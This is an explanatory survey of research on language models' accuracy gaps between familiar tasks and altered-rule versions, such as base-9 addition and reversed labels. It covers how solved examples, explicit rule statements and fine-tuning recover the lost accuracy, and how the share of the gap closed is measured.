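# Closing the gap on counterfactual tasks with demonstrations, stated rules or fine-tuning

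## The gap between familiar and altered tasks, and how its closing is measured

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a user's request, called the prompt, by writing a continuation of it. Training adjusts numbers inside the model called weights. Language models add numbers, write software and judge logical arguments, often very well, but it is hard to tell from the outside how they do it. A model may have learnt a general procedure for addition, which still works when the conditions change, or a memorised one, which works only under the conditions most common in its training text.

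To tell these possibilities apart, researchers change one rule of a familiar task and keep everything else the same. For example, if the default task is addition in base 10, the counterfactual version might be addition in base 9. Models often do much worse on the counterfactual version. Researchers have tried to recover the lost accuracy with solved examples in the prompt, a fuller statement of the new rule, and brief further training. How much accuracy each method restores, and how it does so, is evidence about what the model had originally learnt.

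### Tasks, worlds and the comprehension check

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat a task as a function f_w: X → Y, which maps an input x to an output y under a "world" w. The world is the set of conditions that determine the right answer, such as the number base in arithmetic or the number from which a programming language starts counting list items. The default world is the set of conditions behind most instances of the task in ordinary text, and a counterfactual world differs from it in some condition. "Counterfactual" has a weak sense here, since base 9 is nothing new and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their altered conditions are absent from the training text.

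The sum 27 + 62 has different answers in base 10 and base 9. In base 10, the right-hand column gives 7 + 2 = 9, which is a single digit, so nothing is carried. The left-hand column gives 2 + 6 = 8, and the answer is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column that reaches nine overflows. The right-hand column adds up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again, and the answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, because 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and their sum is 81, which is nine squared and is written as 100 in base 9.

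The procedure is the same in both bases except for the value at which a column overflows. A model that has learned the general procedure only has to change that value, but a model that has merely stored 89 as the answer to 27 + 62 has no way to work out the new answer. Wu and colleagues also left out sums such as 12 + 13, which come to 25 in both bases, so that a model could not get any item right by adding in decimal.

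They write the model's own attempt at the function as

h(f, w, x) = argmax over y′ of P(y′ | prompt_f(f, x), prompt_w(w)),

that is, the answer y′ to which the model gives the highest probability after reading one piece of text that describes the task and the instance, and another that describes the world. Accuracy on the default task minus accuracy on the counterfactual task is the gap. It counts as a sign of memorised procedures only if the two versions are about equally hard, which, as Wu and colleagues grant, nobody can always arrange.

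A model may also score low because it did not take in the sentence that changes the rule. To test for this, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, a much simpler task g_w that uses the same description of the world and whose answer also differs between the two worlds. For number bases, they ask which number comes next. After 18 comes 19 in base 10, but 20 in base 9. Half of the 200 questions for each base start from a number that ends in the highest digit and half from one that ends in 0, so a model cannot pass by always carrying. For the programming task, they invent a language identical to Python except that it counts from 1. They then ask for the fourth item of "qrstu", which is "t" in that language (Python's index 4 would return "u"). A high score on the check makes misunderstanding an unlikely cause of failure on the main task. A low score leaves the cause open, especially since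 the check itself takes some skill.

### What the first measurements found

Wu and colleagues built eleven such tasks and ran them on four models from early 2023: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude 1.3 from Anthropic, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. These models are now outdated, so their scores are little guide to current systems, but they do show what the method detects. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy, in per cent, on six of the tasks. The prompts included an instruction to think step by step, which leads the model to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer.

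| Task | Altered condition | Default | Altered | Gap | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Output of a program | Lists count from 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| SET card game | One attribute follows a new rule | 100 | 61 | 39 | 96 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100 |
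| Notes of a known melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 19.4 | 94.3 |
| Logical inference | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |

GPT-4 passed most of the comprehension checks, so its gaps probably don't come from misunderstanding the altered tasks. The other three models did far worse at base 9. GPT-3.5 solved 9.8% of the sums, Claude 0.9% and PaLM-2 0.6%, although all three added well in base 10. But Claude and PaLM-2 also failed about half of the base-9 comprehension questions, so some of their loss may come from confusion about what a base is.

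The way the logical inference task was altered may explain its small gap. Wu and colleagues made the premises false by replacing words, for instance swapping one kind of object for another. A model could undo the replacement, solve the familiar version and translate the answer back. That would be a shortcut, a method that gives right answers on some cases without following the intended rule, and the researchers found no good way to prevent it.

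Altered tasks also differ in how familiar they are. Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 solved 82.3% of base-8 sums but only 23.4% of base-9 sums, even though 9 is closer to 10. Accuracy was higher for base 8, which is common in computing and so in text about computing, and this suggests memorisation. Yet on most tasks the models stayed above chance under the altered rule, and models that did better on the default version usually did better on the altered one too. Wu and colleagues concluded that general and memorised procedures coexist in the same model, in proportions that vary with the task.

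### The gap in reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Since then developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, often using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. These models should lose less accuracy when a rule changes, because they can work through the new rule before answering.

The closest follow-up, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026), gave the original addition prompt to distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are small models trained on text written by larger ones. An 8-billion-weight model was asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7. It correctly worked out that 6 + 5 makes eleven, or one seven and four left over, so it should write 4 and carry 1. But it then gave the answer as 116 instead of 146. When the researchers forced its reasoning to begin with "Okay", the same model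 wrote a much longer chain, did the sum both directly and through base 10, and got 146. Across the counterfactual sums, forcing this slower style raised accuracy by up to 60%, which means that part of the gap in these models comes from how they approach the problem by default, and not from lacking the rule.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 120 billion weights, on arithmetic with numbers of one to ten digits in bases 7 and 10. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. In base 10, the models left no addition problem unsolved. In base 7, where the prompt explained the carrying rule, they left an average of 40% of the multiplication problems unsolved. The difference between these figures doesn't measure the gap between the bases, because the operations also differ, and a limit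 on the length of each attempt may account for some of the failures. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt and 98% within 32, so it evidently could reach the right answers but seldom did so in a single run. An ability that is present but not normally shown is called a latent competence. A single accuracy figure can't show whether demonstrations, stated rules or fine-tuning merely uncover one.

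The gaps are also large outside number bases. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with altered rules. The model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the one with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. One problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication, so that 2 + 3 × 4 makes 20, but the model kept using the usual order. In logic, *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) reports an average difference of 14 points between problems that agree with world knowledge and problems that contradict it, close to GPT-4's 16 points on other problems in 2023. The difference depended on the form of the argument and hardly at all on the number of reasoning steps. It was minimal for simple affirmative inferences and exceeded 30 points for the disjunctive syllogism, which concludes B from "A or B" and "not A".

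None of these works reruns the eleven-task suite, so their results can't be compared directly with the 2023 scores. None gives an altered-task score for a leading commercial model of 2026 either. The gap persists in small and mid-range reasoning models, but this evidence doesn't show how large it is in leading models.

Two further measurements show that the default score depends on the length of the numbers and the amount of reasoning. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on plain decimal sums of up to 100 digits, asking for only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. Many of the errors were wrong carries in columns that sum to 9 or 10. A column sum of 9 requires a carry in base 9 but not, by itself, in base 10. *Efficient numeracy in language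 models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 added correctly in 98.4% of cases at its highest reasoning setting and 76.6% at its lowest. For multiplication, the figures were 97.8% and 14.2%. Comparing a base-10 score from one setting with a base-9 score from another would show a gap even if the model were equally good in both bases, so both scores have to come from the same setting, with numbers of the same length.

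### Three remedies

The first remedy is the demonstration, a solved example placed in the prompt before the real question. The model's weights do not change, so any improvement is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the examples in the prompt. A demonstration without steps gives only the problem and its answer, such as 27 + 62 = 100 in base 9, so the model must infer the steps. A demonstration with steps also shows the two column sums and the two carries, which the model can imitate. Wu and colleagues tried up to sixteen examples with steps, which narrowed GPT-4's gap in base 9 but did not close it.

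A rule statement describes the altered rule in words. The baseline prompt must already contain some such statement, or the model could not know that anything had changed. The addition prompt that Nguyen and colleagues reused states that all numbers are in base 7 and lists the digits. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to carry 1 to the next position when a column reaches 7. A fuller statement might set out the whole method or supply an addition table. The remedy is therefore the detail added to the baseline prompt, and a study has to report how much that prompt already contained. Adding detail does not guarantee that the gap will close. In the card game SET, three cards normally form a set if each attribute is the same on all of them or different on all of them. The prompt for the altered version explained at some length that two cards must now match in number and the third must differ,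 but GPT-4 still lost 39 points.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on examples of the altered task, perhaps thousands of base-9 sums. The experimenter then tests the model without help in the prompt. Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. A low-rank adapter needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 4,096 × 8 numbers in each of B and A, or 65,536 in total, about 0.4% of the original. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. With either form, good scores on base-9 sums may show only that the model has now memorised base 9 as well. Researchers are therefore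 interested in held-out variants, which are altered rules that appear in neither the training examples nor the demonstrations, such as base 11 for a model that has practised only base 9.

### The share of the gap closed

To compare remedies across tasks one needs a common measure. Let D₀ and C₀ be the default and counterfactual accuracy before the remedy, and C₁ the counterfactual accuracy after it. Then

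share of the gap closed = (C₁ − C₀) / (D₀ − C₀).

Suppose a model solves 90% of base-10 sums and 40% of base-9 sums, a gap of 50 points. After eight demonstrations, it solves 70% of the base-9 sums. This 30-point gain closes 30/50, or 60%, of the gap.

The formula leaves out D₁, the default accuracy after the remedy, and this omission causes most of its problems. Wu and colleagues ran nearly all their tasks with and without the step-by-step instruction, so their scores provide real examples if one treats that instruction as a remedy. In the table's word-order task, the model has to identify the main subject and verb of English sentences with an unusual word order, and the altered score is the average over five such orders. Scores are in per cent and gaps in percentage points, with the value before the instruction first.

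| Model and task | Default | Altered | Gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, SET | 100 → 100 | 21 → 61 | 79 → 39 | 51% |
| GPT-4, output of a program | 58.4 → 73.5 | 18.6 → 24.8 | 39.8 → 48.7 | 16% |
| GPT-4, word order | 88 → 76 | 65.6 → 68.6 | 22.4 → 7.4 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5, SET | 73 → 37 | 4 → 7 | 69 → 30 | 4% |

Only the first row is straightforward. GPT-3.5's gap on SET shrank by more than half because the model became worse at the ordinary game and hardly better at the altered one, so the share closed, 4%, is the more accurate measure there. With program output, the gap grew even though the share closed was positive, because the instruction helped the default task more than the altered one.

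The share can also overstate a model's improvement. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first model's base-9 accuracy from 40% to 90% but lowers its base-10 accuracy from 90% to 50%. The formula gives 100%, even though the model lost 40 points in base 10 while gaining 50 in base 9. That loss is decisive for a claim about general competence, so a study should report all four scores alongside the share.

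Near the ceiling the measure becomes unstable because its denominator, the initial gap, is tiny. After one demonstration, GPT-4 solved 97.3% of base-8 sums and 99.7% of base-10 sums. A second demonstration raised base-8 accuracy to 99.1%, which closed three quarters of the gap but added only 18 correct sums in 1,000. By contrast, the 51% in the table's first row represents 40 problems in 100. Harder items widen the gap again. Without demonstrations, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 60.2% on two-digit sums to 24.0% on four-digit sums in base 8, but only from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10.

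A remedy can close part of the gap just by making a model guess at random, if the model started below chance because it kept applying the old rule. In one of the spatial tasks, which turned the compass directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4 without the step-by-step instruction placed the objects correctly in 6% of rooms, against 79% in the default version. Random placement would succeed in about 17%, so a remedy that only replaced the old rule with guessing would close about 15% of the gap. The usual correction for guessing, which subtracts chance accuracy from every score, does not fix this. When chance accuracy is the same in both versions, the subtraction leaves the share of the gap closed unchanged.

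On yes-or-no questions the effect could be far greater. If the items are chosen so that the old rule is always wrong, a model that always follows the old rule scores zero, and switching to coin-flipping raises its score to 50%. High chance accuracy also narrows the gap itself. In the chess task, where half of the openings were legal, GPT-3.5 without the step-by-step instruction scored 60.1% on ordinary openings and 54.4% on altered ones, a gap of 5.7 points. With 400 openings, pure guessing has a standard error of 2.5 points, so luck could appear to close nearly half of that gap. PaLM-2 scored 48.0% and 51.5% on the same openings, so its gap is negative and the share closed is meaningless.

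## Worked examples in the prompt

Solved examples are the easiest remedy to try, and on arithmetic in unusual number bases they recover most, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Without examples, GPT-4 got six in ten base-9 sums wrong. With sixteen examples, it got about one in nine wrong in base 9, but only one in a thousand wrong in base 10.

### Up to sixteen solved sums

The table shows GPT-4's percentage accuracy when Wu and colleagues put up to sixteen two-digit addition problems, solved step by step, before the question. The model again wrote out its own steps.

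| Examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Sixteen examples closed 84% of the original gap in base 9, 73% in base 11 and 61% in base 16. These shares differ mainly because accuracy without examples varied from 38.6% to 74.0% across the three bases. With sixteen examples, it was between 86.9% and 88.7% in all three, which left gaps of 11 to 13 points. In base 8 the share was 104%, because accuracy with sixteen examples was higher than base 10 accuracy without examples.

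A single example almost closed the gap in base 8. One example is unlikely to have taught GPT-4 octal arithmetic, so this is a good candidate for latent competence. Part of the gain also made up for accuracy lost to the step-by-step instruction, since GPT-4 had solved 82.3% of these sums without it. The example probably showed the model what the steps should look like. Without the instruction, GPT-4 scored 100% in base 10, so the gap was much smaller, and the result with the example closes 85% of it.

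In bases 11 and 16, by contrast, the first example lowered accuracy, by 30.8 points in base 11 and 24.9 in base 16. GPT-4 needed four examples in base 11 and eight in base 16 to do better than it had with none. If only one example had been tested, demonstrations would have appeared to double the gap in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the cause may be the letters that serve as digits in these two bases, where A stands for ten and, in base 16, F for fifteen. They did not test this. The explanation is at least plausible, since one sum of two-digit numbers can show only a few of the letters, or none, and the model may imitate its format without learning how to treat the rest. If so, an example full of letters should lower accuracy less than one without any, which would be easy to check.

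Wu and colleagues also note that the gains level off towards sixteen examples, and conclude that more examples are unlikely to eliminate the gap, at least in arithmetic. The base-9 results support this conclusion. Successive doublings from one example to sixteen raised accuracy by 18.9, 12.7, 6.1 and 2.6 points. If every further doubling added half as much as the one before, accuracy would never pass 91%.

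The evidence for a plateau is weaker in the other two bases, where the last doubling of examples still cut the error rate by about a third, from 20.4% to 13.1% in base 11 and from 16.5% to 11.3% in base 16. At that pace, 64 examples would leave an error rate of about 5% in base 11. Six data points are too few to tell whether errors would keep falling at that pace or level off, and the experiment covers only one task and one model from early 2023. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might exist, but they think it unlikely that any prompt would close the gap completely, because the gap appeared in all their tasks despite their different prompts.

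### Recognising a familiar task or learning a new one

The examples probably didn't help by telling GPT-4 which base to use. The prompt already named the base, and one bare answer would often have been enough to work it out. If 27 + 62 = 100 in some base b, then

(2b + 7) + (6b + 2) = b², or b² − 8b − 9 = 0,

and the only positive solution is b = 9. Fifteen more examples add nothing to this. Yet accuracy in base 9 rose by another 40 points between the first example and the sixteenth, so the later ones must have supplied something other than the identity of the rule.

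Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which examples can raise accuracy. In task recognition, the model uses them to tell which familiar task it is facing, and then answers from what it learnt in training. In task learning, it takes a new mapping from inputs to answers out of the examples themselves. Formally, if the prompt holds K pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), a model that only recognises tasks satisfies

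p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}).

The model's answer depends on which inputs and answers appear in the prompt, but not on how they are paired. A list of film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" is obviously a sentiment classification task, even if half the labels are wrong.

Recognising the task is often enough for a model to do a default task, but it may cause errors on an altered one, because the model recognises the familiar version. Similarly, a reader who recognises a page of sums as addition will add in base 10 unless they notice that the answers shown don't fit.

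Pan and colleagues ran 16 text classification datasets under three conditions to measure recognition and learning separately. The first used ordinary examples with correct labels. The second kept the ordinary wording but drew the labels at random, so the model could use only recognition. The third removed all description of the task and replaced the labels with arbitrary characters such as 0 and 1, so the model had to learn the mapping. Because even 0 tends to be associated with "negative" in ordinary text, they drew a new assignment of characters for every prompt.

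They tested three model families of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA and OPT, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy was about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by around 10 points after eight examples, and larger models did hardly better. With arbitrary characters as labels, small models gained nothing from additional examples, while the largest ones improved steadily. Sixteen examples were enough for the largest GPT-3 and OPT models to match their accuracy with ordinary labels. Accuracy rose more slowly for natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another and is harder than judging sentiment.

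GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 rises steadily with more examples, which looks more like learning than recognition, since recognition should be complete after a few. The base 8 results look more like recognition. This is only an analogy, because Pan and colleagues studied classification, not multi-step procedures. They also concede that what they call task learning might itself be an advanced kind of recognition, in which a model matches the pattern in the examples to a concept from its training. This could be true of Wu and colleagues' sums, because base-9 arithmetic occurs in ordinary text.

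Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) give better evidence that models can learn something new from a prompt, in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models which of the two had written each one. The messages had never been public, so no model could have been trained on these writing styles paired with these names. Given examples, nearly every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The researchers also repeated the random-label test with a more sensitive measure, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Random labels sometimes barely changed accuracy, but they nearly always lowered this probability, which means that the models had been using the pairing of inputs and labels.

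The two abilities may interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both during training and found that they compete. Models did worse at in-context learning overall when the competition was stronger.

### Reversed labels

Learning arbitrary labels doesn't require a model to override anything it learned in training. To test whether examples can override a trained rule, experimenters reverse the labels, marking every favourable review in the prompt "negative" and every hostile one "positive". This is about as clean as an altered rule can be, because the texts and the two possible answers stay the same, and a model that can sort reviews correctly only has to swap its answer at the end. A change of number base is less clean, because it also changes how often columns carry and how many digits the answers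 have.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the example labels in six two-way classification tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and whether two questions are duplicates. Each prompt contained 16 examples per class in a bare input-and-output format. They marked the answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples perfectly would score zero.

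Small models' answers hardly changed. The GPT-3 models dropped to about 50% and stayed there, which suggests that the reversed examples disrupted their usual answers without teaching them the reversal. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell much further, from 90.3% with ordinary examples to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it agreed with the reversed labels on 77.5% of the items. If reversing the examples had not changed its accuracy, it would have agreed with them on only 9.7%. By this measure the examples closed 84% of the gap, the same share as sixteen examples did in base 9. But random guessing would have closed 50%, so the GPT-3 models' gain is no evidence that they learned the reversal, and some of text-davinci-002's gain may be weak evidence.

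Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, made reversal harder. With fully reversed examples, Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, never went clearly below 50%. The tuned models did better with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", where the smallest gained 9.6 points over its untuned counterpart. Tuning had improved the models' ability to learn a mapping, but it had strengthened their reliance on the labels' ordinary meaning even more. This may not hold for every kind of tuning. The model that reversed its answers readily, text-davinci-002, belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Wei and colleagues could not compare it with an untuned version because they did not know how the two differed.

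They concluded that large models can override what they learnt in training and that small ones cannot. Kossen and colleagues dispute both claims. They repeated the experiment on LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and found that smaller models also shifted their predictions when the labels changed, and that even large ones never switched completely. Accuracy on the reversed labels rose well above chance, but the models' confidence in their answers stayed lower than with ordinary labels.

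They measured this uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each possible label. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally probable. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, reversing the labels raised entropy by 0.17 on a dataset of film reviews and by 1.00 on one of news stories sorted by topic. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase on the film reviews is like going from 95% sure to 88% sure.

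Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether overriding means giving the new answer more often than the old one, which large models of 2023 did, or treating the new rule as they would a familiar one, which they didn't. The first sense is the relevant one for the gap as measured by accuracy, but the second matters for harder tasks. A slight leaning towards the old rule may seldom change a single two-way choice, but it has more chances to cause an error in a sum with several columns, because the model has to get each column right.

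### More than sixteen examples

Kossen and colleagues tested more than the usual handful of examples. A language model computes a prediction at every point in its prompt, so they could get the whole learning curve from one pass through the model: its prediction for the second example after seeing one, for the third after seeing two, and so on up to the longest prompt the model accepts.

With reversed labels, the curves flattened, and the difference in certainty remained at the maximum length. The models learnt arbitrary labels such as A and B more slowly than ordinary ones but faster than reversed ones, and it made no difference which letter stood for "positive". We would expect this if the obstacle is the old meaning of the labels rather than the novelty of the task. Kossen and colleagues concluded that no number of examples in the prompt removes the effect of training. Telling the models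 that the labels were reversed helped at first, but made no difference once the prompt held enough examples.

This finding and Wu and colleagues' plateau at sixteen examples rest on different evidence, though they seem to agree. GPT-4 still got more than a tenth of the base-9 sums wrong, while with reversed labels the clearest remaining difference was in the models' certainty. Kossen and colleagues also stopped adding examples because their models' prompts were limited to a few thousand tokens (fragments of words). Some newer models accept prompts hundreds of times longer, and the 2023 curves don't establish whether these models' results would flatten at the same level.

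The order of the examples mattered too. Kossen and colleagues switched the labels from ordinary to reversed halfway through the prompt, switched them from reversed to ordinary, or alternated between the two. When a model had seen equally many examples of each kind, it favoured the rule it had seen most recently, whereas a statistical analysis that pooled the examples would give the same answer in any order. Examples right before the question have the most influence on whether a model follows an altered rule, so adding examples at the top of a long prompt may achieve less than their number suggests.

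More recent models can learn a good deal from 32 examples even without written reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested them on graphs, networks of points joined by lines, with each point named after a fruit. The model had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one, answering with only a single item from a list. The test used graphs of five shapes, with 300 questions for each setting and 0, 2, 8 or 32 solved examples. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus all improved substantially with more examples, and GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% with 32.

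A model might score above chance here just by ruling out unlikely fruits, so the experimenters also shuffled the question's sequence of fruits, which traces a path through the graph. The closed models did clearly worse on the shuffled version, which means they were using the structure and not just eliminating candidates. An earlier test on smaller Qwen3 models had shown only a marginal difference. The fruits have no default arrangement that a model could have memorised, so the closed models' result is evidence of task learning in current systems, but it doesn't show how well they overcome a familiar rule.

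*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) comes somewhat closer to that question by putting the misleading belief in the prompt instead of the weights. Models had to predict numbers from a description of their average and a set of examples. The prompt warned that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the true average could be any whole number from 100 to 999. When the examples contradicted the description, models that reasoned before answering relied less on the description, as they should. With reasoning, four of the six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, predicted nearly as well as the reference method. Opus 4.6 fell short when the experimenters turned off its reasoning and changed nothing else.

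This shows that a reasoning model can weigh examples against a stated belief when it knows how reliable the belief is. The result may not carry over to altered tasks, because a model that adds in base 10 out of habit from training isn't told how likely that rule is to be wrong in the task at hand. It still suggests that tests of whether examples can override old habits should report results with and without reasoning, which the early work on reversed labels could not do.

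### Examples that make matters worse

In the experiments on number bases and reversed labels, the examples followed the altered rule. An example that follows the ordinary rule can mislead a model if the question looks almost the same. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MATH-Perturb* by rewriting each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. The simple versions, which usually changed the numbers, could still be solved by the original method. The hard versions changed a few words so that the original method no longer worked. They therefore go further than most counterfactual tasks, in which the general procedure still works.

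In one of the original problems, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 groups of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people have an order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second person must therefore be in the middle, which leaves 10 × 2 = 20 of the 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. With no example in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved this version in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one.

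Huang and colleagues then put the original problem and its solution into the prompt as a demonstration. As expected, this helped nearly every model with the simple versions. With the hard versions, gains and losses almost cancelled out, and the net improvement was under five points for most models. Large commercial models solved 24 to 40% of the problems they had previously got wrong, presumably because seeing the solution helped them recall useful mathematics, but they failed on 18 to 40% of those they had previously solved. Both effects were smaller for small open models, with gains of 2 to 15% and losses of 4 to 15%.

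The demonstration changed the outcome of many problems, but the net difference was small because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Studies of demonstrations should therefore count both the problems a model newly solves and those it newly gets wrong. The same applies to altered tasks, where a demonstration might close a modest share of the gap while causing many new errors. The better models were also more easily misled, perhaps because they make more use of whatever is in the prompt.

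Demonstrations can harm reasoning models even when they contain nothing misleading. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open-weight reasoning models high-quality solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. For each test question, they chose the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 solved ones. The questions came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All five models did worse with examples, and accuracy fell further as examples were added. On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA, the drop was 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three.

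Surprisingly, this also happened to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, even though the examples should have been familiar to them. Wang, Liang and colleagues identify two causes. Sometimes the model treated the new question as if it were the one in the example, and copied steps or even the answer. At other times it failed to use the part of the example's method that would have helped. One question concerned a row of 16 chairs and ruled out any arrangement in which someone has neighbours on both sides. The example had a stricter condition, that no two items may be adjacent, and handled it by listing all the forbidden pairs. The model should have listed forbidden groups of three in the same way, but it skipped the listing and adopted the stricter condition.

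This closely resembles what happens on altered tasks, where a model also replaces an unfamiliar condition with a similar one it knows. Here the familiar condition came from the prompt, whereas it usually comes from training.

To see at which stage the damage occurs, one can split the model's work into two parts. If D stands for the examples, x for the question, z for the model's written reasoning and y for its answer, then

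p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) · p(y | x, z, D).

The examples can affect the reasoning through the first factor and the answer through the second. Wang, Liang and colleagues let the models reason with the examples in view but removed the examples before the models answered. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, so part of the harm came from copying the examples when answering. Accuracy was still lower than without examples, so the reasoning had suffered too.

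They then tried a longer procedure. The model notes how the example differs from the question, writes down which techniques should carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the example's solution. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 48% on AIME, up from 34% when answering directly. o1-mini, a reasoning model from the same company, gained only 2.7 points. The examples evidently contained useful information that the models couldn't extract just by reading them before answering.

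The comparison step is relevant to altered rules because it makes the model state what has changed before it calculates. But Wang, Liang and colleagues used ordinary problems, and Huang and colleagues gave their models demonstrations of the original problem only, so neither experiment shows what happens when a reasoning model sees solved examples of the altered rule. Such examples might well do less harm, since a step copied from a base-9 sum would at least follow base-9 rules.

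The length of demonstrations can also hurt performance. A developer's report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), describes tests on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, examples with longer solutions generally led to better scores, but on harder problems the examples could limit how long the models reasoned. The developers therefore left examples out of the harder tests and sampled many answers from each model. Some models still performed well, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse without examples.

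The length of a model's reasoning may matter a great deal for altered tasks. Nguyen and colleagues found that a small reasoning model got a base-7 sum right only when they pushed it into a longer and slower chain of thought. A solved example in three short lines shows the right rule, but it may also lead the model to stop after three short lines. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, which didn't usually reason at length, so their experiment couldn't have revealed this effect. An experiment on a current model would need to vary the length of the worked solutions, while keeping the sums and the base the same, to separate this effect from that of showing the rule.

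## Stating the altered rule explicitly

A prompt can state the altered rule instead of leaving the model to infer it from solved examples. The statement can range from two words to several hundred entries, and a fuller one leaves less for the model to supply. In 2023, a table of column sums closed about half of the gap that GPT-4 still had after five worked examples. However, some reasoning models in 2025 registered a clearly stated condition but still solved the familiar problem.

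### From naming the base to listing every sum

The table shows four ways to state the rule for a sum such as 27 + 62 in base 9.

| Statement | Example | Work left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Use base 9. | Recall the digits and the point at which a column overflows, choose a method, work out every column |
| Description | The digits are 0 to 8, and a column that reaches nine carries 1. | Put the steps in order, work out every column, keep track of the carries |
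| Steps | Add the right-hand digits, write down the last digit, note the carry, move left. | Work out every column |
| Table of facts | 7 + 2 = 10, 2 + 6 + 1 = 10, and so on. | Find the right entry and copy it |

A table of facts is little use without the steps for applying it, so in practice a prompt includes both. For addition, the table can be short. Each column adds two digits, with or without a carry, so base b has 2b² possible column sums, or 162 in base 9 and 512 in base 16. Few tasks have so few cases. In chess with altered rules, for example, nobody could list every legal position.

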